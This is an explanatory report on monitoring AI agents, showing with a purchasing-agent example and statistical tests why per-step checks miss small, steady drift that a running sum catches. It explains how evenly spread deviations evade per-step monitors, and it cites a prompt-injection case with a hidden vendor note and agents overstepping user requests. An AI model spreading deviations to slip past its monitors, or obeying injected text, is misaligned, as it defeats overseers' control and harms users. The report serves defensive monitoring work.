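# Why checks on single agent steps miss slow cumulative drift

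## Agents, steps, checks and drift

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next. Agents write software, answer email and place orders, sometimes over hundreds of actions with nobody watching. A common safeguard judges each action as it comes up and either allows or blocks it. This safeguard handles cumulative drift badly. In this kind of failure, the agent repeatedly departs from the user's request by a small amount in the same direction. Each action looks fine on its own, but the total becomes something the user would never have agreed to.

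### The loop

People in the field argued for years over what counts as an agent. The definition that stuck among engineers, given in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the model can call on, such as a web search, a shell command or an order form. The model writes a request, and the software around it carries it out and adds the result to the model's input.

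A *step* is one action together with its result, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps in one execution of a task. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) writes a trajectory as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each *a* is an action, each *o* is what the agent observed afterwards, and T is the number of steps. Engineers also call a trajectory a "trace" or "transcript". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses all three words for the same thing and distinguishes them from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, a booking agent may end its transcript with "your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

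An agent's actions at one step affect its later steps in two ways. First, earlier actions and results stay in the model's input as short-term memory. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the example of one needlessly wordy answer setting a precedent for more. Second, actions change the environment the agent works in, so a file it damages at step 10 is still damaged when the agent opens it at step 50.

Errors in a model's input can lead it to make more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, and had them look up a word each turn and add its number to a running sum. The researchers then altered the history to include more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before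 answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and models that reason first are now the usual choice for agents. With any model, though, errors can still affect later steps through the changes an agent makes to the world.

Drift doesn't require either route. An agent with the same slight bias at every step drifts even without feedback, though feedback can make the bias grow.

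### What a per-step check does

A *per-step check* is a rule or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that passes or flags each step based on that step alone. In its general form, the check applies a scoring rule s to step x_t and compares the resulting *score*, s(x_t), with a *threshold* h. It then returns a *verdict*, flagging the step if s(x_t) > h and passing it otherwise.

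In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, a second language model labels a proposed tool call SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. The software converts these labels to risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. It allows the call at the lowest score, examines it more closely at the middle score and blocks it at the highest. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the candidate action. It then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. It receives no information about earlier steps except for any effects still visible on the screen.

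A check is *memoryless* if it gives the same verdict on a step whatever came before it. Many working systems are not fully memoryless. *SafeHarness* adds the last five steps to the judge's input when they are available, and *StepSafe* (2026) includes among "step-level monitors" some that estimate risk from the trajectory so far. The classifier behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The system also counts blocks and escalates to a human after three in a row or twenty in a session. This count is a form of memory, but it records only blocks, so a deviation too small to trigger one adds nothing to it, however often it recurs.

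A check can raise a *false alarm* on healthy behaviour or *miss* harmful behaviour. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Its fast first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions when used alone, but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Reducing misses increases false alarms, and this trade-off recurs in the rest of the report.

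These checks are good at the job they were built to do. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one plainly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The classifier's rate held steady in long sessions, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

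However, all of these figures count single dangerous actions. An order that costs slightly too much is not a dangerous action, so a test that included it would treat it as a harmless case that a good classifier should pass. A check could make no errors of either kind on such a test and still allow a trajectory that ends in a large loss. For drift, the relevant miss is a whole trajectory that becomes unacceptable without ever raising an alarm.

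### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an agent place 400 orders for supplies, each with a target price. The *deviation* of a step measures how far it departs from what the user asked. Here the deviation is the price paid minus the target, in euros.

A healthy agent spends a little above or below the target on each order. Its deviations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of €10. If they follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the orders land within €10 of the target and about 95% within €20. A drifting agent's deviations have the same standard deviation, but it overspends by an average of €2.50 an order, perhaps because it favours suppliers who deliver a day sooner.

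The company can live with some overspending. Its *tolerance*, the total deviation beyond which a trajectory is unacceptable, is €1,000 over the 400 orders. Writing x_t for the deviation of order *t*, the total after *n* orders is

S_n = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n,

and for the drifting agent its expected value is 2.50 × *n*. That reaches €1,000 at order 400. Scatter pushes any particular trajectory somewhat above or below the expected value, so about half of the drifting trajectories stand over the tolerance at that point.

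The drifting agent's average overspend is only a quarter of the ordinary scatter between single orders, so it still comes in under the target on about 40 orders in 100, against 50 for the healthy agent. An order that runs €12 over could come from either agent, and nothing about it would show which. If an auditor were given one order, equally likely to come from either agent, the best possible rule for guessing from the price would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

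From here on, *drift* means a small, persistent deviation in one direction whose total grows with the number of steps, as it does with this agent. Drift is easier to measure in this example than in practice because the amounts are already in euros and the target is fixed. For a deviation such as "this code change went slightly beyond the request", someone has to devise a numerical measure before the deviations can be added up.

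### Five patterns that people call drift

The drift discussed here is steady, as in the example of the purchasing agent at €2.50 over. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* describes much the same thing in long dialogues and calls it "intent drift". Each step appears correct, but the trajectory gradually moves away from what the user wanted. Researchers also use "drift" for several things that behave quite differently.

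Random scatter can accumulate too. After 400 orders, the healthy agent's total is typically about €200 above or below zero. But its errors have no consistent direction, so its total grows far more slowly than the drifting agent's. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, a consistent pull towards the same wrong result, and variance, the inconsistency between repeated attempts at the same task. The paper reports that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is some evidence that not every long failure comes from a steady pull. It is not decisive for drift, because the paper measures variance between attempts, not between the steps of one attempt. An agent that drifted upwards in one run and downwards in the next would count as inconsistent even though it drifted in both.

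A deviation may also rise for a while and then settle. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured at each turn how far a model's predictions diverged from those of a stronger model that kept to the user's goal. They call the gradual divergence "context drift". In their short conversations, it stayed around a level that differed from model to model rather than continuing to grow, and reminding the model of the goal generally lowered that level.

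This result can mislead when applied to the purchasing agent, because it shows only that the divergence of a *single turn* settled. For something like tone, that is reassuring, since a summary that is slightly too chatty at turn 5 and equally chatty at turn 10 has not got worse. But overspending accumulates, so an agent whose overspend settles at €2.50 an order is still drifting, and its total overspend keeps rising. The pattern would be harmless only if the *total* levelled off, say at €150, because the agent can see the remaining budget and buys more cheaply for a while after overspending.

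An error can also come as a sudden jump, as when 211 ordinary orders are followed by one with a misplaced decimal point that costs €1,000. Averages can make such jumps look like gradual decline. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, put documents through twenty successive edits, arranged in pairs so that the second edit should undo the first, and measured how much of the original survived. The best of their 19 models averaged 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after twenty, declining gently in between, but the paper attributes the damage to "sparse but severe errors".

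In the purchasing example, suppose another agent is on target except for a 1-in-400 chance of a €1,000 blunder at each order. Its expected overspend is €2.50 an order, so its line, averaged over many trajectories, is the same as the drifting agent's. A per-step check would catch the blunder immediately but would have almost no evidence of the drift.

Security researchers most often have in mind a forbidden combination of steps. The agent reads a secret and later sends an email. Its task permits each step, but together they leak the secret. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this "safety drift". Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to purchasing in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv,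 which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable.

A per-step check also fails here, because the evidence lies in earlier steps. But the violation takes only one read and one send, not a buildup of small steps, so the remedy is much simpler than for drift. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a classic of computer security, describes a two-state monitor that enforces the rule "no sending after a file has been read". The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then rejects every send. It needs to store only whether a file has been read. A single yes-or-no fact like that would not be enough to show the company that its agent had overspent by €1,000.

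"Drift" also has uses beyond these five. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that overstep their permissions. It reports persistence across repeated runs, where a task that goes wrong once goes wrong in roughly 83 to 86% of its runs on average. This result does not show whether small deviations add up within a run.

### The claim

When harm comes from the total effect of many steps, a check that judges each step alone can pass every step of a trajectory whose total is unacceptable. Lowering the check's threshold catches the drift only by also stopping a lot of healthy work, while a monitor that carries a number forward from step to step can catch it with a tolerable rate of false alarms. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states the first of these claims as fact, writing that drift over hundreds or thousands of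 interactions produces "no detectable anomaly at any single time step". It offers little evidence beyond a simulation whose timescale it treats as an order of magnitude. The claim still needs to be tested both mathematically, which includes a proof of what checks with no memory of earlier steps cannot decide, and against how often real agents fail this way. On the second question, some experiments point to sudden jumps instead of slow drift.

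## How small deviations add up, and which test sees them

### Drift outgrows scatter

The drifting agent's overspending is hard to see in one order but easy in the total for 400 orders, because drift adds up faster than scatter.

Let μ be the drift per order and σ the standard deviation of the scatter. After *n* orders, the drift has contributed *n*μ to the total. The scatter contributes much less than *n*σ, because orders that come in high partly cancel orders that come in low. If the orders are independent, meaning that the scatter of one gives no information about the scatter of another, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The total then has a variance of *n*σ² and a standard deviation of σ√*n*. So the drift exceeds the scatter by a factor of

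*n*μ / (σ√*n*) = √*n* × μ/σ.

For the purchasing agent μ/σ is a quarter, which gives these figures:

| Orders | Total drift | Scatter of the total | Drift ÷ scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2.50 | €10 | 0.25 |
| 16 | €40 | €40 | 1 |
| 100 | €250 | €100 | 2.5 |
| 400 | €1,000 | €200 | 5 |

The accumulated drift equals the scatter in the total after (σ/μ)² orders, here 16, which is too few to tell the two agents apart reliably. For a test to wrongly flag only 1% of healthy trajectories and miss only 1% of drifting ones, the two expected totals must be 4.65 standard deviations apart, which takes 347 orders. Halving the drift quadruples that number, so detecting an agent that overspent by €1.25 an order would take about 1,400.

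The same square root appears in numerical analysis, in the study of rounding errors, the small inaccuracies that arise when a computer stores results to a fixed number of digits. By an old rule of thumb, the error in a long calculation grows with √*n*. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes how Higham and Mary made the rule rigorous by assuming that rounding errors are independent and average zero, an assumption the paper calls useful "if not always realistic". Later work, including *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024), drops the zero-average assumption to allow for systematic bias. As in purchasing, bias matters so much because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

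### Evidence adds up too

The sum is also the best statistic for telling the two agents apart. To see why, take the *likelihood ratio* of an order, which is how many times likelier the drifting agent is than the healthy one to produce that deviation. For two normal distributions with the same scatter, its natural logarithm is

log ratio = (μ/σ²)(x − μ/2) = 0.025 × (x − 1.25).

An order €12 over target scores 0.27, which means a drifting agent is about 1.3 times as likely as a healthy one to place it. An order exactly on target scores slightly below zero, which is weak evidence that the agent is healthy.

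If the orders are independent, the probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its orders. The likelihood ratio of the trajectory is then also a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

log ratio of the trajectory = 0.025 × (S_n − 1.25*n*).

The score depends on the prices only through their total S_n and their number. After 400 orders, a drifting trajectory with the expected total of €1,000 scores 12.5. The drifting agent is therefore about 270,000 times likelier to produce it than an agent that does not drift, even though no single order comes close to showing which agent placed it.

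Alan Turing used this kind of addition to break ciphers in the Second World War. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, measures evidence in decibans, each of which multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. His dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans, his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his sleeping on the ground floor adds 10, for a total of 18.1. An average order from the drifting agent adds 0.14 decibans, and 400 of them add 54. Turing noted that pieces of evidence can be added this way only if they are independent of each other both when the theory is true and when it is false.

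Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *The Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio has the lowest rate of misses. One of their worked examples is the purchasing problem in general form, with normal data, a known standard deviation and a mean that may have shifted. The best test compares the sample average with a threshold, which for a fixed number of orders is equivalent to comparing the sum. The threshold is the same for every upward shift, so the company doesn't need to know how large the drift is, only that it would be upwards.

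### Two tests with the same false-alarm budget

Suppose the company will accept a false alarm on 1% of healthy trajectories. A per-step check runs 400 times per trajectory, so it can flag only about one healthy order in 40,000. Its threshold must therefore be about €40.50 over target.

The drifting agent exceeds €40.50 on about 7 orders in 100,000, compared with 2.5 for the healthy agent. That is nearly three times as often, but still so rare that the per-order check catches only about 3% of drifting trajectories. A test on the final sum has one chance to raise a false alarm instead of 400, so its threshold can be set at 2.33 standard deviations above zero, or about €465. It catches about 99.6% of drifting trajectories.

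The threshold for the sum is well below the €1,000 tolerance because the test is meant to detect bias. A company that only wanted to know whether the total had exceeded the tolerance could compare it with €1,000 directly. The per-step check would have passed nearly all of the drifting trajectories whose totals exceeded €1,000.

Longer trajectories barely help the per-step check, because drift raises the largest deviation in a trajectory by €2.50 however many orders there are. Over 4,000 orders, the drifting agent would overspend by an expected €10,000. But keeping the same false-alarm rate would mean raising the check's threshold to about €45.60, and it would still catch only about 3% of drifting trajectories.

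If the agent instead works normally but one of its 400 orders costs €60 more than it otherwise would, the per-step check catches about 97% of these trajectories. The sum test catches about 2%, hardly more than its false-alarm rate, because €60 is small compared with the total's normal variation of €200.

Between these extremes, the same total overspend can be packed into fewer orders:

| Orders affected | Extra cost of each | Total extra | Per-step check catches | Sum test catches |
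|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | €2.50 | €1,000 | 3% | 99.6% |
| 100 | €10 | €1,000 | 11% | 99.6% |
| 50 | €20 | €1,000 | 64% | 99.6% |
| 40 | €25 | €1,000 | 92% | 99.6% |
| 1 | €60 | €60 | 97% | 2% |

The company loses the same €1,000 in each of the first four rows, but the per-step check ranges from nearly useless to quite good, depending on how concentrated the loss is. The check does worst when an agent spreads its overspending evenly, whether by design or by accident.

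### Few strong anomalies or many weak ones

Statisticians have studied this contrast in general. A *maximum-type* test raises an alarm when the largest of many measurements exceeds a threshold, as a per-step check does over a whole trajectory. A *sum-type* test applies the threshold to the sum of the measurements or of their squares. Statisticians call an effect "sparse" if it touches few measurements and "dense" if it touches many.

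Lin (2025), in *STATS 300C*, notes on Emmanuel Candès's Stanford course, gives a simulation with a million measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate. When four measurements were shifted by 5.45 standard deviations, a test on the largest measurement detected the effect about 94% of the time and a test on the sum of squares about 6%. When 2,400 were shifted by 1.1 standard deviations, the test on the largest measurement detected the effect about 6% of the time and the sum-of-squares test about 66%. In the second case, the largest measurement probably wasn't one of those shifted, since the many unshifted measurements produce bigger extremes by chance.

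*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows when each kind of test is close to the best possible. With *p* measurements, the sum of squares is essentially optimal if at least about √*p* of them carry an effect, and the maximum is optimal if no more than about the fourth root of *p* do. For 400 orders, those thresholds are about 20 and 4, but this is only a rough guide because the theorems describe what happens as *p* becomes very large. Drift affects all 400 orders, far more than the 20 at which the sum of squares becomes essentially optimal.

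Between the two limits, both tests are weaker than they need to be. If 20 of the 400 orders each cost €20 too much, the per-step check catches about 34% of such trajectories and the sum catches about 37%. Counting the orders that are more than €20 over target works better. A healthy trajectory has about nine of these, so a test that raises an alarm at 18 or more stays within the 1% false-alarm budget, and it catches about 61%.

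The statistician John Tukey called this idea "higher criticism". He illustrated it with a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the count to a range of levels. At each level, they take the number of significant results, subtract the number expected by chance, and divide by the standard deviation of the count. Their statistic is the largest of these values. They proved that for very large samples it succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test would, and that it doesn't require advance knowledge of how many measurements are affected or how strongly. They also proved that Fisher's method, a standard sum-type test, fails when fewer than about √*n* of the measurements carry an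 effect and the effect is no larger than the extremes that chance produces.

A company rarely knows which kind of failure to expect, but it can run both tests and split the allowed false-alarm rate between them. If each test gets 0.5%, the thresholds rise to about €42 for a single order and €515 for the sum. Together, the tests then catch about 99% of drifting trajectories and 96% of those with one order €60 too high. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) proves more generally that a combined test is at least as powerful as either of its parts would be at half the combined test's false-alarm rate. Per-step checks are therefore worth keeping even though they detect drift poorly.

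People who build monitors for language models face the same choice when they combine many scores into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). One of its designs takes the highest score in a long text because, as with the €60 order, averaging would dilute harmful content that fills only a small part of it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average.

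In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored each step of an agent's run by how far the model's activations lay from their average in successful runs, then ranked runs by either their highest or their mean score. They evaluated each ranking by AUROC, the chance that a failed run ranks above a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. The mean did slightly better on 1,319 arithmetic problems (0.754 against 0.733), while the maximum did much better on 150 customer-service tasks (0.810 against 0.651). They explain that a wrong answer in arithmetic disturbs several steps mildly, while most of their customer-service failures happen at a single step, where the agent gives up. These results fit the theory but don't test for drift, because the score measures distance in any direction and neither kind of failure is a steady bias.

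### What the calculation assumes

The 99.6% depends on some convenient assumptions. Independence is the one most likely to fail with agents, because their errors are correlated across steps, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The size of the effect is less clear. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that agents' reliability falls faster on long tasks than independent errors would predict, and infers that errors are positively correlated. That inference is doubtful because, at a given error rate, clustered errors leave more trajectories free of errors. An error rate that rises during a task would explain the finding better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews results consistent with a rate that rises after a first error, but warns that most are observational and that harder tasks may explain part of the pattern.

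The sum test's performance depends heavily on the form the dependence takes. Suppose each order's scatter has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous order's, and the correlation fades over later orders. The total then scatters by €272 instead of €200. If the company kept its threshold at €465, it would falsely flag about 4% of healthy trajectories. With the threshold corrected to about €634, the test would still catch 91% of drifting trajectories.

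A much weaker correlation does more damage if all the orders share it. Market prices might be a little high throughout one trajectory and a little low throughout another, so that even a healthy agent's average deviation varies between trajectories with a standard deviation of €1. The deviations of any two orders in a trajectory then have a correlation of only about 0.01. But the shared part doesn't cancel, so it grows with *n* just as drift does. After 400 orders the total has a standard deviation of €447, the threshold has to rise to about €1,040, and the test catches only 46% of drifting trajectories. More orders would hardly help, because the total drift can never be more than 2.5 times the standard deviation, which limits detection to 57%. The shared error barely affects the per-step check. The sum therefore keeps its large advantage only if the average error in the reference prices is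 much smaller than the drift.

When steps depend on each other, the log-likelihood ratio of a trajectory is still a sum, but each term must compare the step's probability under the two hypotheses *given everything before it*. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this approach for deployed models, reducing each interaction to a score and then looking for a change in how the score behaves given its past. Someone has to model that behaviour, which is much harder than adding up a separate score for each step.

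The company also has to know the scatter, and an error in it affects the per-step check more than the sum. If the true standard deviation is €12 instead of €10, false alarms rise from 1% to about 3% for the sum but to about 14% for the per-step check. The per-step threshold is set by the rarest one order in 40,000, where a small error in the assumed distribution matters most. A monitor can estimate what is normal from trusted runs, as Naagarajan and Streif did, but the estimate goes out of date. When they made their agent's choices more random, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference and recovered to 0.814 with a new one.

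The sum test also gets most of its power from knowing that the deviations share a direction. If the company doesn't know whether a drift would be upwards or downwards, it can watch for totals beyond €515 either way and still catch about 99%. The test loses far more power if the direction changes from order to order. An agent that was €2.50 too high on half its orders and €2.50 too low on the rest would have an expected total of zero. That is fine for a budget but might not be for quantities, since too many printers don't make up for too few chairs. Adding the squared deviations instead would stop them from cancelling, but that test would catch only about 8% of such trajectories.

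Finally, the deviations need a common scale. Euros provide one, but a coding agent might stray from its instructions in several ways that have no common unit. Naagarajan and Streif measured each of their signals in standard deviations from its value in successful runs and added them with equal weights. Tuning the weights on known failures raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. However, this scale measures how unusual a step is, so harmless steps can score high and harmful ones can look ordinary.

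The scale can be as crude as a record of whether each order came in above its target. If the healthy agent exceeds the target on half its orders and the drifting agent on about 60%, an alarm at 224 or more orders above target stays within the 1% budget and catches about 95% of drifting trajectories, almost as many as the exact prices do. But the yes-or-no question has to separate some ordinary orders from others. A judge that labels only outrageous orders unsafe would label nearly all 800 orders from the two agents safe, so adding up its labels would reveal almost nothing.

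## Setting an alarm threshold under a false-alarm budget

The 1% limit in the comparison above is a *false-alarm budget*, the rate of alarms on healthy trajectories that an operator will accept. Operators state these budgets in three units, and a figure that looks strict in one unit can be very loose in another.

### Three units for one budget

The rate per step, *p*, is the fraction of healthy steps that the check flags. If the steps are independent, a healthy trajectory of *n* steps escapes without a flag with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the rate per trajectory is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The mean number of steps between false alarms is 1/*p*. For 400 orders, the three units compare as follows:

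| Rate per step | Rate per trajectory | Mean steps between alarms | Threshold, in standard deviations | Threshold, in euros over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 100 | 2.3 | €23.30 |
| 0.25% | 63% | 400 | 2.8 | €28.10 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 1,000 | 3.1 | €30.90 |
| 0.0025% | 1% | about 40,000 | 4.1 | €40.50 |

Even a check that passes 99% of healthy orders raises a false alarm on 98% of healthy 400-order trajectories, and it flags four orders in each on average. A mean of 400 orders between false alarms is also misleading, because 63% of healthy trajectories of that length would still raise one. The gaps between alarms vary widely, and most are shorter than the mean.

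A monitor that remembers earlier steps has no fixed false-alarm rate per step, so its designers usually quote the mean number of steps, A, before a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm within *n* steps is then roughly 1 − e^(−*n*/A). Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that this approximation becomes exact for a broad class of such monitors as the threshold rises. Some statisticians prefer a stricter budget that limits the chance of a false alarm within any batch of successive observations. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes this as a more exhaustive measure. This budget suits an agent that runs indefinitely, since there are no completed trajectories to count.

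*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies the conversion to patients who have had a heart attack. At one threshold, the monitor goes 180 measurements on average before a false alarm, which gives a 28% chance of one within the first 60. But 39% of the patients who survived set off an alarm that early. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, though less than those of patients who died. An agent's healthy behaviour may likewise vary more than the operator's model allows, and false alarms will then be more frequent than calculated.

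### Thresholds from whole trajectories

The conversion from steps to trajectories also assumes that scores at different steps are independent. If a monitor's score changed only once every 20 steps, a trajectory of 400 steps would contain 20 independent scores, and a 1% false-alarm rate per step would produce an alarm on 18% of healthy trajectories instead of 98%. The check would still flag four steps per trajectory on average, but the flags would come in clusters. A threshold of 3.3 standard deviations would keep the trajectory rate at 1%, so the 4.1 calculated for independent steps would be higher than necessary. A mild correlation, such as 0.3 between neighbouring orders, would hardly change the trajectory rate, because two neighbours would rarely both be extreme.

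Operators can avoid modelling the correlation. A check raises an alarm on a trajectory exactly when the trajectory's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator can record the highest score of each healthy trajectory and set the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure with a guarantee. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is no more than 1%, the procedure needs at least 299 healthy trajectories. With exactly 299, it sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. With fewer, it returns an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

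Sadhuka and colleagues tested alarm thresholds with verifiers, models that estimate after each step how likely the agent is to succeed. On a set of questions called HotpotQA, they set a loose budget that allowed false alarms on 40% of successful trajectories. The obvious rule, which stops a trajectory whenever the estimated chance of success falls below 40%, stopped 60% of the successful ones. Recalibrating the estimates to match observed success rates also failed to keep false alarms within budget, because each step is another chance for a calibrated score to fall below the threshold. Setting the threshold from whole trajectories kept false alarms within budget, at 12%, but the check caught only 36% of failures. Combining the scores from all the steps so far, with the threshold set in the same way, raised detection to 78% of failures, with false alarms at 31%.

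### Why a lower threshold doesn't rescue the check

With a threshold of €40.50, the per-order check catches about 3% of drifting trajectories, while the check on the sum catches 99.6%. The company could lower the per-order threshold to catch more, but drifting and healthy orders are so similar that false alarms would rise almost as quickly. At three standard deviations, or €30, the check flags 0.135% of healthy orders and 0.298% of drifting ones, a rate only about 2.2 times as high.

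Over 400 orders, a threshold of €35 raises an alarm on 21% of drifting trajectories and 9% of healthy ones. At €30 the figures are 70% and 42%. To catch as many drifting trajectories as the sum does, the company would have to lower the threshold to about €24.50, where the check would also stop 94% of healthy trajectories.

### How many alarms are true

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 drifts. Out of 100,000 trajectories, 100 drift and 99,900 are healthy. A 1% budget allows 999 false alarms, and the sum test adds about 100 true ones, so about 9% of its alarms are true. In general, if a fraction π of trajectories drift, and a test flags a fraction *d* of those and *f* of healthy ones, the share of true alarms is

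π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such software more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

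The remedy is a stricter budget, which only one of the purchasing company's tests can afford:

| False alarms on healthy trajectories | Sum test catches | True share of its alarms | Per-step check catches | True share of its alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 9% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 49% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 90% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Tightening the false-alarm budget loses the sum test a tenth of its detections, but leaves nearly all its alarms true. The per-step check loses detections almost as fast as false alarms, so it raises about 300 false alarms for each true one however strict the budget. An auditor who investigated them would soon start ignoring them. These figures count only drift as a true detection, and the per-step check would be more useful to a company that also wanted to catch serious errors in single steps.

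### Counting flags instead of acting on each

Security teams must choose between investigating every weak signal, which is costly, and ignoring the signals, which makes them useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to address this problem. A related approach for agents is to let individual flags pass and raise an alarm only when too many accumulate. This can work well, depending on where the operator sets the threshold for a flag.

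Let *c* be that threshold in standard deviations above the healthy mean, Φ(*c*) the fraction of healthy orders below it, and φ(*c*) the height of the normal curve there. A small drift of δ standard deviations raises the chance of a flag by about δφ(*c*). Over *n* orders it adds *n*δφ(*c*) flags, while the count ordinarily scatters by √(*n*Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*))). Dividing the two gives

√*n* × δ × φ(*c*) / √(Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*))).

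For the sum of the full prices, the corresponding ratio is √*n* × δ. The square of the extra factor,

φ(*c*)² / [Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*))],

is the share of the information about drift that survives when the company keeps only the flags. A share of one half means that the count needs twice as many orders to do as well as the sum.

The table gives this share for four thresholds, with the number of flags that keeps false alarms within 1% of healthy trajectories and the fraction of drifting trajectories that the count then catches:

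| Flag orders above target by more than | Information kept | Flags on a healthy trajectory, on average | Alarm at | Drifting trajectories caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 64% | 200 | 224 | 95% |
| €10 | 44% | 63 | 82 | 86% |
| €20 | 13% | 9 | 18 | 34% |
| €30 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 4 | 3% |

Flagging orders at €30 would be a sensible way to choose individual orders for review, but counting those flags catches no more drift than the original per-order check. Most of the evidence of drift comes from ordinary orders, where the agent is slightly above target a little too often, and a high threshold treats all of those orders alike.

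The company therefore needs two thresholds. It can split its 1% budget as before, keep the €42 limit for blocking single orders, and separately count the orders that come in above target by any amount, raising an alarm when the count reaches 227. The count then catches about 91% of drifting trajectories. Exceeding the target alone must not interrupt the agent, since half of all healthy orders do so. If the check produces a numerical score, the company should store that score instead of a flag, because a flag discards information.

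### A deployed classifier over a long session

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a useful real case because Anthropic has published its error rates. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages, CLAUDE.md (a file of standing instructions), and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups such as file searches. The software removes tool results, with a few exceptions, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the verdict. One exception is that the classifier is told whether there is uncommitted work before a command that would discard it. The software also removes the agent's own messages. Anthropic says this is to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision.

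If errors were independent, a session with 400 checked actions would average 1.6 false blocks at the classifier's 0.4% rate, and about 80% of such sessions would have at least one. Half would have their first within 173 actions. Meeting a budget of a 1% chance of a false block per session would require an error rate about 160 times lower. The fast first stage alone, with its 8.5% false-alarm rate, would interrupt healthy work about once every 12 actions.

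Users can tolerate this rate because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false block means a single retry. Anthropic notes that the same rate would be a serious problem if every false block ended the session. A drift alarm is closer to that case, because it casts doubt on the whole trajectory and someone has to review it. A per-step false-alarm budget that suits blocking is therefore far too loose for drift.

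Real sessions may contain fewer blocks than the independent calculation suggests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. At 0.4% per action, 10% would correspond to only 26 checked actions per session. Gusto's sessions may be that short, or the blocks may cluster in a few of them. The 10% also includes correct denials, so it isn't a per-session false-alarm rate.

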